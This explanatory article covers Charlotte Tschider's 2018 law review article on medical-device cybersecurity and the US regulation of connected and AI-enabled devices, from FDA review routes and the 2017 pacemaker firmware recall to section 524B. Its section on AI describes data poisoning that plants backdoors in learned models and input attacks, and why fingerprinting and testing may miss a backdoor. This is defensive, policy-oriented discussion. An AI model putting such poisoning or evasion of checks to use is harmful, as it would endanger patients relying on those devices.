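# Charlotte Tschider's "Deus ex Machina" on cybersecurity and AI in medical devices

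## The article, its author and the law it addressed

"Deus ex Machina" is a 2018 law review article by Charlotte Tschider, an American legal scholar of cybersecurity, privacy and medical technology. It concerns protecting patients from cyberattacks when their treatment depends on a medical device that exchanges data with other machines or whose software has learned its task from data. An attacker who breaks into an insulin pump, for example, may be able to change the dose, and The Regulatory Review's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Medical Devices* (2022) warns that such manipulation can endanger lives. In 2017, US law made such attacks punishable by prison and required hospitals to guard their records, but it placed far fewer duties on the company that designed the pump. The article is part of the debate over how to fill that gap. It appears to have no freely available full text, so this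 account relies on its title, its publication record and the colloquium at which Tschider presented it. Views from her later work are attributed to those works by title.

The article begins on page 177 of volume 5 of the Savannah Law Review. Tschider's CV gives its subtitle as "Managing Cybersecurity Threats for Patients of the Future", while some citations of the same article give one that begins "Regulating Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence". The main title is the Latin name for the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve an otherwise unresolvable plot. The review was based at Savannah Law School, which announced in 2018 that it would close. This may be one reason copies are scarce.

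### The colloquium

Tschider presented the paper on September 15, 2017, at the review's annual symposium, titled "Rise of the Automatons" that year. The Faculty Lounge's *Rise of the Automatons* (2017) reproduces the breathless call for papers. It opens with a coming "massive legal battle" between humans and AI, then turns to the Singularity (the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond all human intelligence). It then describes the year 2034, when hackers have broken into law firms' files, bedroom speakers, teddy bears with cameras, and pacemakers. The organizers booked Wendell Wallach, an ethicist of emerging technology at the Hastings Center and Yale, for the keynote.

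Most of the suggested themes had little to do with medicine. The organizers wanted papers on displaced workers, the automation of legal jobs and the legal rights of robots. At least one paper went beyond these themes, *I Am the Master* (Corcos, 2018), which discussed images of AI in popular culture. Pacemaker hacking was a more practical subject than robot rights, because real patients used the devices and their regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had already published two sets of security recommendations for device makers.

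Tschider wrote the article mainly in 2017. The symposium required an abstract by July 17, 2017, and a finished paper one month after the event, for publication in the spring. *Corcos on Some Popular Culture Images of AI In Humanity's Courtroom* (2018), a blog notice of May 14, 2018, still describes Corcos as "publishing" her contribution, so the issue may have run a little late. Congress did not make any security duties for connected devices binding until the end of 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a fair reading of the article has to set that provision aside.

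### The author

Tschider taught herself to code at 15 in Bismarck, North Dakota, and worked for ten years in technology, security and compliance before law school, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Faculty Profile Charlotte Tschider*. Her page on bepress, a host for scholars' papers, lists nearly two decades of corporate work in total and three employers: the retailer Target, the travel company Carlson Wagonlit and the device maker Medtronic. It also lists professional certificates in information security and in US and European privacy law, which few law professors hold.

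Tschider worked at Medtronic on the protection of health data from 2015 to 2020, according to her CV. The job overlapped with her first academic posts, a fellowship in health law at DePaul University (2018–2019) and a visiting post at the University of Nebraska (2019–2020), and she wrote all of "Deus ex Machina" while working at the company. Medtronic sells pacemakers and insulin pumps, the two devices that come up most often in this debate. She therefore saw from the inside how a large manufacturer handles security, and any new duty on manufacturers would have applied to her own employer. She wrote with some experience of what compliance costs, but it would be a mistake to read the article as the company's position.

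Tschider joined Loyola University Chicago in 2020 and is now a full professor there. According to the university's current page, *Charlotte Tschider*, she has written more than 30 academic works, most of them on AI, data protection, cybersecurity and medical devices, and has a book, *Cyborg Health*, under contract.

### Connected devices and AI-enabled devices

A connected device is a medical device that exchanges data with a network, a phone, another device or a programmer (the console a clinic uses to read and adjust an implant). The wireless pacemaker is the standard example. According to The National Law Review's *Hacking Health Care*, it regulates the heartbeat, records the heart's activity and sends that record to doctors, who can reprogram the device.

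In a St. Jude Medical system that LexBlog describes, a home transmitter called the Merlin@home reads data from the patient's implanted heart device by radio. It sends the data over a landline, cellular link or wireless internet connection to the company's patient care network, where the physician can retrieve them. This spares the patient a trip to the clinic, but a weakness in the transmitter, the public telecommunications network or the company's servers may now affect the heart. The risk depends partly on whether a link only carries readings out or also carries commands in, although an attacker may use it in ways its designers did not intend.

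An AI-enabled device is a medical device whose function depends on a model learned from data. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of QuantX, a program that helps radiologists judge breast images. In machine learning, an engineer supplies many examples and the software identifies which features of the data go with which result, whereas in an ordinary program the engineer writes the rules. In Tschider's reconstruction, QuantX was probably trained on images from women with and without a breast cancer diagnosis. Training produces a new algorithm that no person wrote line by line. The algorithm indicates whether cancer seems likely in a new scan, and a radiologist has to confirm the diagnosis.

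Tschider worries about two properties of such software. First, people often cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. The legal scholar Nicholson Price had earlier coined the phrase "black-box medicine" for this problem. Second, the model may go on learning after sale, so the device in use may differ from the one regulators examined. She calls the combination "dynamic inscrutability". Her 2021 article gives the second property more weight than it had in the market at the time. She describes algorithms that update automatically as new data come in, whereas the FDA observed in 2019 that the AI-enabled devices it had authorized so far typically had locked models, which stay fixed unless the manufacturer changes them. A locked model can be just as opaque, but its behavior on a given scan does not change from day to day. The term "AI-enabled device" covers devices with either kind of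 model.

A medical device can be connected without using AI, as a pacemaker can, and a diagnostic AI program can work without any link to a patient's body. Tschider opens the 2021 article with CorPath, a surgical robot from the company Corindus that combines connectivity and AI. In December 2018, Corindus announced that a physician assisted by AI software had, for the first time, used the robot on a human patient from a different location. The procedure was a coronary angioplasty, in which the physician guides a catheter into the arteries of the heart and leaves behind a stent, a small tube that keeps the vessel open. The operation is fairly routine when the doctor stands at the table, but doing it remotely also requires that nobody interrupts the connection or takes it over.

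### How the FDA reviews a device

The FDA has had authority over medical devices since 1938, but its role was modest until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Under that law, the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many of the simplest products need no review before sale. For the rest, a manufacturer usually takes one of three routes, which differ in how closely the FDA examines the device.

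The 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, is by far the most common. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on the market, the "predicate", and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The new device must have the same intended use. It must also use either the same technology or a different one that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and performs as safely and as well. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. Corindus obtained a clearance in March 2018 for an automated movement feature of CorPath. Because the new device is judged against the predicate, it inherits a good deal from it, and the predicate may date from a time when nobody designed devices to withstand attack.

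A device of a new kind has no predicate. If its risk is low to moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, asking the FDA to classify the device on its own merits. The agency can attach special controls, such as particular tests or labeling, and once it grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones. QuantX came to market this way in 2017. According to Tschider, the radiologist's role in the diagnosis provided a human check that lowered the risk to patients, so the FDA's review was lighter. She adds that it is easy to imagine later systems that omit this check or give the result to a practitioner with no training in oncology.

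Premarket approval is the strictest route, for devices that sustain life or carry a high risk of serious harm, such as implantable pacemakers. The manufacturer has to give the FDA a reasonable assurance, based on valid scientific evidence and usually on clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) review.

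The route also affects injured patients' legal claims. The 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from" or "in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this rules out, or preempts, most injury claims over devices with premarket approval. Claims over 510(k) devices fared much better in *Lohr*, because a finding of equivalence is not a federal judgment that the design is safe. Pacemaker patients are therefore in the weakest position in court, because their devices go through premarket approval, the most careful form of review.

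None of this regulatory system was designed with attackers in mind. A reviewer examines a device's design as of a certain date and considers how it might wear out, malfunction or confuse its user. A pacemaker then stays in the body for years, during which people find flaws in its software and publish tools to exploit them. An intruder deliberately looks for weak points and may find one that no clinical trial could have revealed. The FDA tried to address this through its guidance documents, which in 2017 were recommendations.

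### Why the health privacy law did not fill the gap

Americans who worry about the security of health information tend to think first of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Under its security rule, organizations must analyze the risks to electronic health information and protect its confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the rule applies only to "covered entities" and their "business associates". Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and health care providers who send bills or similar transactions electronically. A business associate is a company that handles patient information for a covered entity.

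Under HIPAA, a manufacturer that builds a device and sells it to a hospital is usually neither a covered entity nor a business associate. But a pump maker that ships supplies to patients and bills their insurers electronically counts as a covered provider. A company that stores patients' readings for a clinic, as in the St. Jude arrangement, would ordinarily be a business associate for that service and has to secure the records on its servers. Even then, the duty applies only to the information and does not require the company to design the implant so that it rejects unauthorized commands.

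HIPAA's second limit is that it protects information about patients, and an attacker can hurt a patient without seeking any. This would remain true even if Congress extended the law to every device maker. The security rule is relevant when someone falsifies a glucose reading in a hospital's records, because that damages the integrity of health information, but someone who instructs a pacemaker to change its rhythm may never open a record.

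Criminal law does apply to the attacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intrusion into computers, and the Federal Anti-Tampering Act punishes tampering with consumer products, including medical devices. Both carry heavy penalties, but these do little to deter attacks because investigators often cannot identify who was responsible. Neither statute requires manufacturers to make their devices difficult to break into.

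## How a security flaw in a medical device can harm a patient

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the damage an intruder can do by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the information. Integrity means that data and commands stay as their authorized source created them. Availability means that the device and its data work when someone needs them. According to The Regulatory Review, the medical researchers Nicole Thomasian and Eli Adashi divide the risks of medical devices in the same way. The division is useful because an intruder in an insulin pump can affect the patient very differently depending on which property fails.

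Suppose the pump belongs to a woman with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin. If a stranger copies her dosing history, the pump's confidentiality is breached. The stranger learns that she is diabetic and roughly when she eats and sleeps. She could be embarrassed or even lose her job, but her blood sugar does not change. If the stranger falsifies a glucose reading or sends a false command, the pump loses integrity and her dose may change. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets acids build up in her blood, which can also kill her. If the stranger stops the pump, it loses availability and she runs short of insulin. Pumps normally use only fast-acting insulin, so she has no slow-acting reserve in her body and can become seriously ill within hours. However, she is more likely to notice that the pump has stopped than that it is using false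 data.

A data breach is a loss of confidentiality, often on a huge scale. Packel (2025), in *Cyber Attacks and the Dark Web*, reports that large health care breaches involved six million patient records in 2010 and 170 million in 2024. Those patients face a risk of fraud and identity theft. The figures don't measure physical injuries, so a fatal dose from a hijacked pump would not add to them. A breach can still lead to physical injury, because an intruder may use stolen information, such as a pump's identifying number, to take control of the device.

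### The 2017 pacemaker correction

One of the best-documented cases concerns pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017. The security firm MedSec found weaknesses in the company's heart devices and made them public in 2016 with Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. The bet was a good reason to doubt the claims, but the FDA investigated and confirmed that the pacemakers were vulnerable. It published its notice on August 29, 2017, seventeen days before Tschider presented "Deus ex Machina".

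According to the notice, which CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces, an unauthorized person could reach a patient's pacemaker with commercially available equipment and change its programming. This could drain the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. A government advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), separates three flaws, which happen to match the three headings:

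| What the flaw allowed | Property lost | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from someone without authorization | Integrity | 7.5 |
| Repeated radio contact that runs down the battery | Availability | 5.3 |
| Reading of patient information sent without encryption (Accent and Anthem models only) | Confidentiality | 3.1 |

An attacker would have needed considerable skill and had to be within radio range of the patient. Researchers had demonstrated such an attack in public, but nobody had published the code for it. The flaws affected 465,000 implanted pacemakers in the United States and, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*, about 750,000 in all. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by the flaws.

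The remedy was an update to the pacemaker's firmware, the software built into the device. The update required any machine trying to communicate with the pacemaker to show that it was authorized. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, calls this the first FDA recall over cybersecurity risk. The recall did not require patients to give up their pacemakers, and both the FDA and Abbott advised against removing the devices as a precaution. But patients did have to visit a clinic, because the home transmitter could not install the update. Installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute.

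The update also carried risks. In St. Jude's earlier firmware updates, 0.161% of devices had gone back to the old version after an incomplete installation, 0.023% had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating the devices of all 465,000 American patients would have caused about 750 to revert, 107 to lose their settings and 14 to fail. Failure is an emergency for a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker, so the FDA suggested that doctors update these patients' devices where they had temporary pacing and a replacement device at hand.

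Doctors and patients had to weigh this small, roughly known risk against a risk of attack that nobody could quantify. The FDA told doctors to consider how dependent the patient was on the pacemaker, how old the device was and what the patient preferred, rather than telling everyone to accept the update. That seems right, since a patient due for a new pacemaker in a few months would gain little from the update.

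In 2018 Abbott extended the security update to its implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. The three minutes matter more for these devices because they cannot deliver a shock during the update, according to Abbott's guidance to doctors (2019). By January 2022 fewer than 25% of patients with certain Abbott pacemakers or defibrillators had the updated firmware, according to a press release from the publisher Elsevier, *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022). The press release describes a woman whose defibrillator shocked her unnecessarily, probably because she had never received the update. If her doctors are right, missing a security update can harm patients, as a faulty update can.

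### What AI adds

Tschider's 2021 article cites "Deus ex Machina" for its description of how connected devices work together. The device on or in the patient is part of a system that also includes large stores of data, remote connections and AI software on distant computers.

The 2021 article describes several hypothetical attacks on medical devices that use AI. In one, someone alters the data behind an algorithm that controls a brain stimulator, causing it to raise the electrical stimulus beyond its usual limits and damage the brain. In another, a surgical robot loses access to its data during an operation. The harm from a diagnostic program such as QuantX is less direct, but a doctor who knows little about cancer might trust a false result and give a healthy patient radiation or chemotherapy. The stimulator example assumes that the implant delivers whatever stimulus the software specifies.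 A built-in maximum that the software could not override would limit the current, though altered data could still spoil the treatment.

Attackers can interfere with a learned model in ways that have no close equivalent in ordinary software. *Addressing the Vectors for Attack on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) describes two of them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns, so that it learns something false or acquires a hidden weakness (a "backdoor") that the attacker can use later. In an input attack, the attacker alters what the model receives, such as a scan, so that it gives a wrong answer. Developers have trouble detecting input attacks because the attacker does not have to corrupt the system beforehand. Poisoning usually requires access to the training data, but it can affect every patient whose device runs the resulting model, whereas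 an altered scan mostly endangers one person.

In *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen imagine an attack that makes an AI-controlled insulin pump malfunction. They add that such attacks could make patients lose trust in the health system. They examine dataset poisoning, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the theft of data or source code. Of these three threats, only dataset poisoning is specific to AI.

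Concern about these attacks has grown since Tschider wrote. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which draws on device recalls, reports of adverse events and known vulnerabilities, warns that a cyberattack can endanger patients by making a device's model predict incorrectly. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI, including questions about poisoning. Some of the questions concern products that have only a USB port and never connect to the internet, which makes sense because a poisoned model is already inside the device when the customer buys it.

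### Testing "dynamic inscrutability"

Tschider argues in the 2021 article that dynamic inscrutability, her term for AI being both opaque and able to keep learning, makes AI systems more vulnerable to cyberattack, because people may not notice an unauthorized change to the data or the algorithm until after someone is hurt. How far this is true depends on whether the model is still learning.

The manufacturer of a fixed model that reads breast scans can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short number that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the file. Each device can then check its own copy against that number. This check works even if nobody understands the model, so opacity alone does not hide tampering after sale. Opacity can still hide poisoning before sale, in which case the manufacturer fingerprints a model that is already corrupt and every copy passes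 the check. The check also misses input attacks, because they don't change the model.

If the model keeps learning from new scans, its file changes in normal use, so a new fingerprint is no longer a sign of an intruder. Attackers can also try to poison the model for as long as it keeps learning. The manufacturer can still test every new version on the same set of scans and hold back any that does worse. But a backdoor may respond only to an unusual feature that none of those scans contain. Tschider's claim is therefore strong for models that keep learning and weaker for fixed ones.

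Tschider also doubts that patients and doctors will catch the errors. Her example is the Advisor Pro from DreaMed Diabetes, which uses cloud software to recommend insulin doses. If such a system wrongly reports that a patient's blood sugar is high, she will probably not question it and may receive insulin she does not need. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's output automation bias. A finger-prick test would expose the false reading, but she is unlikely to take one unless she already suspects a problem.

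### What has happened to patients

Researchers have repeatedly broken into medical devices. In 2011 the security analyst Jay Radcliffe showed that he could disable an insulin pump, or make it deliver an overdose, from 150 feet away. The following year another researcher, Barnaby Jack, stood 300 feet from a transparent mannequin and made its pump empty itself. In 2013 the Mayo Clinic gave a team of hackers a week with forty medical devices, and they broke into every one. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Hacked* (2018), former vice president Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator turned off in 2007 because he feared assassination.

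These demonstrations prove that the flaws were real, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone would exploit them, because the researchers had time to prepare and no reason to fear arrest. Stronger security might also have kept out people who break into devices for good reasons, such as the families of people with diabetes in the Nightscout project. They extracted readings from Dexcom glucose monitors so that, for example, a father could follow his child's blood sugar from a distance.

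The alerts listed on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page from 2013 to 2025 are the most useful record of security flaws in devices in use. In 2015 Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that an outsider could reach one of the company's infusion pumps through a hospital's network. In 2019 the FDA advised patients to replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps. In 2022 it warned that someone near a newer Medtronic pump might be able to change the dose, but only by gaining access while the pump was pairing with its other components. The FDA does not know of any injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in the listed cases, or of anyone purposely targeting a device in clinical use.

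Twelve years of alerts without a confirmed victim suggest that attacks that harm patients are at most rare, though the FDA may not hear of every one. An overdose from a false command can look just like one from a malfunction or a patient's mistake, and a doctor who does not suspect an attack has no reason to look for one. The Regulatory Review dates the first known cyberattack on medical devices to 2017. This was probably WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world that May and locked some hospital scanners along with ordinary computers, without anyone having to target medical devices.

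WannaCry was ransomware, which locks an organization's computers until it pays. The evidence of harm from ransomware is much stronger. Ransomware played a part in the breaches that affected 69% of the patients in Packel's 2024 figures. The Medical Futurist cites a study of 374 ransomware attacks on health care, almost half of which disrupted treatment. Computers went down, staff canceled appointments and ambulances had to go elsewhere. The Health Care Industry Cybersecurity Task Force, which Congress ordered in 2015, had already warned of such interruptions in its *Report on Improving Cybersecurity in the Health Care Industry* (2017), which describes cybersecurity problems as "at their heart patient safety issues".

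It is harder to say how many patients have died as a result. About one in five health care organizations that suffered a cyberattack reported higher mortality afterwards, according to The Regulatory Review. But the organizations reported this themselves, and a hospital's death rate can rise for many reasons. Delays very plausibly kill some patients, for example when an ambulance carrying a stroke victim has to drive to a more distant hospital. But these delays come from a loss of availability across a whole hospital, so we can learn little from them about the chance that someone will attack a particular patient's pacemaker.

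AI has recently made cyberattacks easier. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a general rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The pacemaker case was reassuring partly because an attacker would need considerable skill, some of which AI can now supply. The attacker would still have to get close to the patient, but that isn't necessary for attacking a hospital pump that can be reached through the network, or the servers an AI-enabled device depends on.

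## What the FDA recommends and what the law requires

### Advice and binding rules

By 2018 the FDA had published a good deal of advice on keeping attackers out of medical devices, but no law required manufacturers to follow it. Statutes passed by Congress, such as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, are binding. So are regulations, which the FDA can issue where a statute authorizes it, usually after publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Guidance only gives the FDA's view of how to comply with statutes and regulations. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that "should" marks a recommendation and that a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

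In 2018 the FDA could not punish a manufacturer just for ignoring its security guidance, but it could act if that neglect also broke a binding rule. The quality system regulation required manufacturers to control their designs, test their software and correct defects, though it did not mention hackers. In April 2017 the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter under this regulation, partly because the company had not properly included the findings of an outside security assessment in its risk analysis for its heart devices. A company that ignores such a letter risks seizure of its products, an injunction or fines. The FDA could also order a recall if a device was reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death.

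Reviewers had more power before a device went on sale, because they could refuse it as unsafe. This was simplest under premarket approval. Under the 510(k) route, the new device is compared with a predicate, which may be just as easy to break into. The FDA says it also considers how the device's surroundings have changed since the predicate. Its example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent and keep it off the market. The example comes from 2026, but it relies on the ordinary equivalence test, so a reviewer could have reasoned the same way in 2018. A company that ignored the guidance therefore risked delaying its launch.

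### The 2014 and 2016 guidance

Under the FDA's premarket guidance of October 2014, manufacturers designing a device should first list what an attacker might target in it and how, then estimate the likelihood of an attack and its effect on patients. They should then choose protections that match these risks and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The FDA suggested, for example, that devices log users out after a time and accept only software updates that carry proof of their origin. It asked manufacturers to submit this analysis, a plan for later updates, and instructions for users. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the instructions were to cover protections suited to the place of use, such as antivirus software or a firewall.

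No manufacturer can find every flaw before sale, so the postmarket guidance of December 2016 addresses flaws found later. In *Managing Medical Device Cybersecurity in the Postmarket*, Schwartz presented it for the FDA as the other half of an approach that covers a device's whole life. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should watch for reports of flaws and give outside researchers a way to submit them, then judge how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly it could hurt a patient.

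The result determines whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled". A risk is controlled if the remaining chance of harm to a patient is acceptably low, given the protections already in place. Suppose an intruder can read an insulin pump's error log but cannot use that access to change the dose. This risk is controlled, so the manufacturer can fix the problem in a routine update and normally doesn't have to report the fix to the FDA. If anyone within radio range can make the pump deliver an overdose, the risk is uncontrolled, and the manufacturer should act as quickly as possible.

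A binding regulation also requires manufacturers to report corrections that they make to reduce a risk to health. The FDA offered not to enforce this for an uncontrolled risk if the company met four conditions:

- It knew of no death or serious injury from the flaw.
- It told customers within 30 days of learning of the flaw and gave them interim protections.
- It distributed a fix within 60 days.
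- It belonged to an organization through which companies share information about threats.

This was a sensible bargain. The FDA gave up some paperwork and gained a deadline that it had no power to impose directly.

### Objections to the guidance

Critics mostly complained that the guidance was voluntary. In *Assessing The FDA's Cybersecurity Guidelines For Medical Device Manufacturers*, Spaniel and a colleague discuss the January 2016 draft and accuse the agency of offering "subtle suggestions" where it should enforce. The usual reply is that regulation stifles innovation. A better one is that methods of attack change faster than regulations, so a rule that names particular protections may be out of date before the FDA can amend it. But this is an argument only against detailed rules, since a law can require a company to fix dangerous flaws promptly without telling it how.

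Kersbergen (2017), in *Patient Safety Should Include Patient Privacy*, objects to the draft's treatment of privacy. The problem remained in the final version because the FDA defined patient harm as damage to health and expressly excluded the loss of confidential information. A flaw that exposed every patient's records could therefore count as a controlled risk. In the FDA's defense, Congress gave it the job of ensuring that devices are safe and effective, and other agencies enforce privacy law. But safety and privacy are hard to separate when a thief can use stolen information to take over a pump.

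Tschider's 2021 article, *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, raises two further problems with the FDA's review of AI in general, which also apply to security. First, Tschider argues that AI is so opaque and changeable that nobody can predict all the hazards a faulty system might pose. A manufacturer following the 2014 guidance had to list the threats in advance, and such a list would soon be incomplete for a model that keeps learning. The best reply is that the 2016 guidance was meant for unforeseen flaws, which a company can fix without having predicted them, provided somebody notices them.

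Second, she points out that the FDA reviews software separately from devices. Her main concern is how this affects injury lawsuits, but it can also leave a security gap. The FDA has authorized insulin pumps, glucose sensors and dosing software as separate products that work together. Even if each is secure by itself, an attacker may be able to exploit the trust between them, because the pump follows the software's commands and the software relies on the sensor's readings. Separate review does let a company improve one part without resubmitting the others, and reviewers can ask how each part checks the messages it receives.

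### Section 524B

Congress dealt with the first complaint by enacting section 524B on December 29, 2022. The section took effect on March 29, 2023, and applies to anyone who asks the FDA to authorize a "cyber device" by any of the three main routes. A cyber device includes software that the company installed or authorized, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack.

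The FDA reads the second condition very broadly. It includes devices that could connect by accident, and it counts Bluetooth, USB ports and even the magnetic link between an implant and a clinic's programmer, because if a device can go online, someone may eventually put it online, whatever the designer intended. This reading is only guidance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. A manufacturer could argue that a pacemaker with only a magnetic link does not "connect to the internet", though few would want to fight the agency whose permission they need.

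The company must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws within a reasonable time once the device is on the market. The plan must include coordinated disclosure, in which the company and whoever found the flaw agree on when to make it public. The company must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must release patches. Patches for known, unacceptable but less dangerous flaws may follow a regular schedule that the company can justify, but it must release patches as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. Congress wrote the FDA's 2016 distinction into law, but without the 60-day timeline. According to the FDA, a surgical robot may need more frequent updates than a thermometer, although a thermometer on a hospital network can give an attacker a way to reach other devices.

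Finally, the company must give the FDA a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and other components in the device's software. Manufacturers build on code from many suppliers, and one faulty component can end up in hundreds of products. In 2019 researchers announced URGENT/11, a set of flaws in networking code that many kinds of medical device used. With an up-to-date list, a manufacturer can look up whether its products contain a faulty component instead of investigating each one. The FDA recommends that hospitals get the list too, in machine-readable form, with the date each supplier will stop supporting its component. The list is less informative for an AI-enabled device, because it can name the software that runs the model without showing whether someone poisoned the training data.

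The FDA has two ways to enforce these duties. It can refuse an incomplete application, though until October 2023 it generally didn't do so on this ground alone, to give companies time to adjust. It can also seek fines or an injunction if a company fails to maintain its security processes or provide patches, which is a "prohibited act" under the statute. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the same failures. This second power matters more for patients because it continues after authorization.

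### The current premarket guidance

The FDA issued a draft replacement for the 2014 guidance in October 2018, a few months after Tschider's article was due to appear. It finalized the replacement in 2023 as *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Finalizes Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance for Medical Devices*, notes that the final version also addressed AI and cloud-based devices. The FDA issued another version in June 2025. The current version, dated February 3, 2026, aligns the guidance with a new quality regulation that took effect the day before.

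The FDA now asks for much more evidence than it did in 2014. It recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker already controls the hospital's network and can alter or replay messages. It also asks them to have testers try to break in, and to report how independent those testers were of the designers. In 2014 the agency asked manufacturers to estimate how probable an attack was. It now says that neither past data nor modeling can provide that estimate, and asks how easily someone could exploit a flaw instead. This is an improvement, since the lack of attacks on a device so far may only mean that nobody has tried. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are still not binding but advises companies to check their practices against them.

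### Models that change after sale

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes it as a supplement to the general security guidance. The draft lists threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, altered inputs, theft of the model and extraction of its training data. The FDA recommends that manufacturers include these threats in their risk analysis and show that their protections work. It is unclear whether the FDA has issued a final version, but this makes little legal difference because the final version would also be guidance.

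A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission to make a significant change to a device. This rule suits hardware better than an AI model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. In the same 2022 law that created section 524B, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. In its guidance on these plans for AI, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain what it will change, how it will retrain and test the model, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

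The company may use a plan to release a series of fixed versions, and it can fingerprint and test each one. This partly addresses Tschider's worry about models that change after review. Because a model with a backdoor could still pass the tests, a good plan would also control who can add training data and require the company to keep a clean earlier version it can restore.

The 2026 guidance has a weakness in how it treats retraining. The FDA considers algorithm changes unlikely to affect security if they leave the software's structure and connections unchanged, and it asks for less documentation of them. That is reasonable when an engineer corrects a formula, but retraining a model on new data can also leave the structure unchanged while giving an attacker another chance to poison the data. The FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer can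 still ask about poisoning.

### A new insulin pump

Suppose a company applies in 2026 to sell an insulin pump that sends glucose readings to the cloud, where a learned model sets the dose. Because the pump is clearly a cyber device, the company has to submit its plan and its list of components, and if a flaw allows overdoses, it has to patch that flaw as soon as possible. So the old complaint that security is voluntary is mostly out of date. But the statute's standards are only "reasonable" assurance and a "reasonable" time, and the specific tests for poisoning are FDA recommendations.

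The other objections have weakened less. The duty to secure related systems covers the company's own cloud servers, which narrows the gap between software and device. But if another company makes the glucose sensor, each company is responsible mainly for its own product. The FDA now lists confidentiality among its security objectives, but the company may wait until the next regular update to fix a flaw that only exposes records. Nobody can yet predict everything that might go wrong with the dosing model. A built-in maximum dose would help, even against an unforeseen attack.

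### An older pacemaker

A patient whose pacemaker the FDA approved in 2019 gains much less from Section 524B. The section applies when a company files an application, so it places no new duty on the maker of an older device that remains unchanged. The law for this patient is therefore close to what it was in 2018. The FDA can still enforce the quality regulation and use its recall powers, and the 2016 guidance still advises the company on patches.

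That changes if the company modifies the pacemaker in a way that requires a new submission. Even if the only change is a new sterilization method, the FDA says the company must supply a security plan and a list of components, and it asks whether the device has any critical flaws. Pacemaker makers file such submissions often, so the law will gradually apply to many older models. It is less clear how much this helps people who already have a pacemaker. The FDA recommends, but does not require, that security plans account for devices that are no longer sold but still in use.

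Some old implants also cannot support stronger security. MITRE's *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2026) discusses the move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and a small chip from 2019 may lack the memory or battery power for it. When a patch exists, the company only has to make it available, and it cannot make patients come to the clinic to get it, as the slow uptake of Abbott's update showed. The FDA recommends that before a company stops supporting a device, it tell users how it will transfer the risk to them. A hospital can put an old infusion pump behind a firewall, but a patient can do very little to protect an old pacemaker.

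## Which security duties manufacturers should owe

### Tschider's case for letting patients sue

The exact duties Tschider proposed in "Deus ex Machina" are hard to establish, because copies are scarce and few other scholars seem to have cited the article. The clearest citation is her own, in her 2021 article. Corbin wrote *When "Things" Go Wrong*, about liability for hacked devices, a year or so after "Deus ex Machina" was due to appear. It cites a different Tschider article, *Enhancing Cybersecurity for the Digital Health Marketplace* (2017), on the growth of connected devices and the black-market value of medical records. Tschider's better-known work is therefore the best guide to her position, though her views may have changed after 2018.

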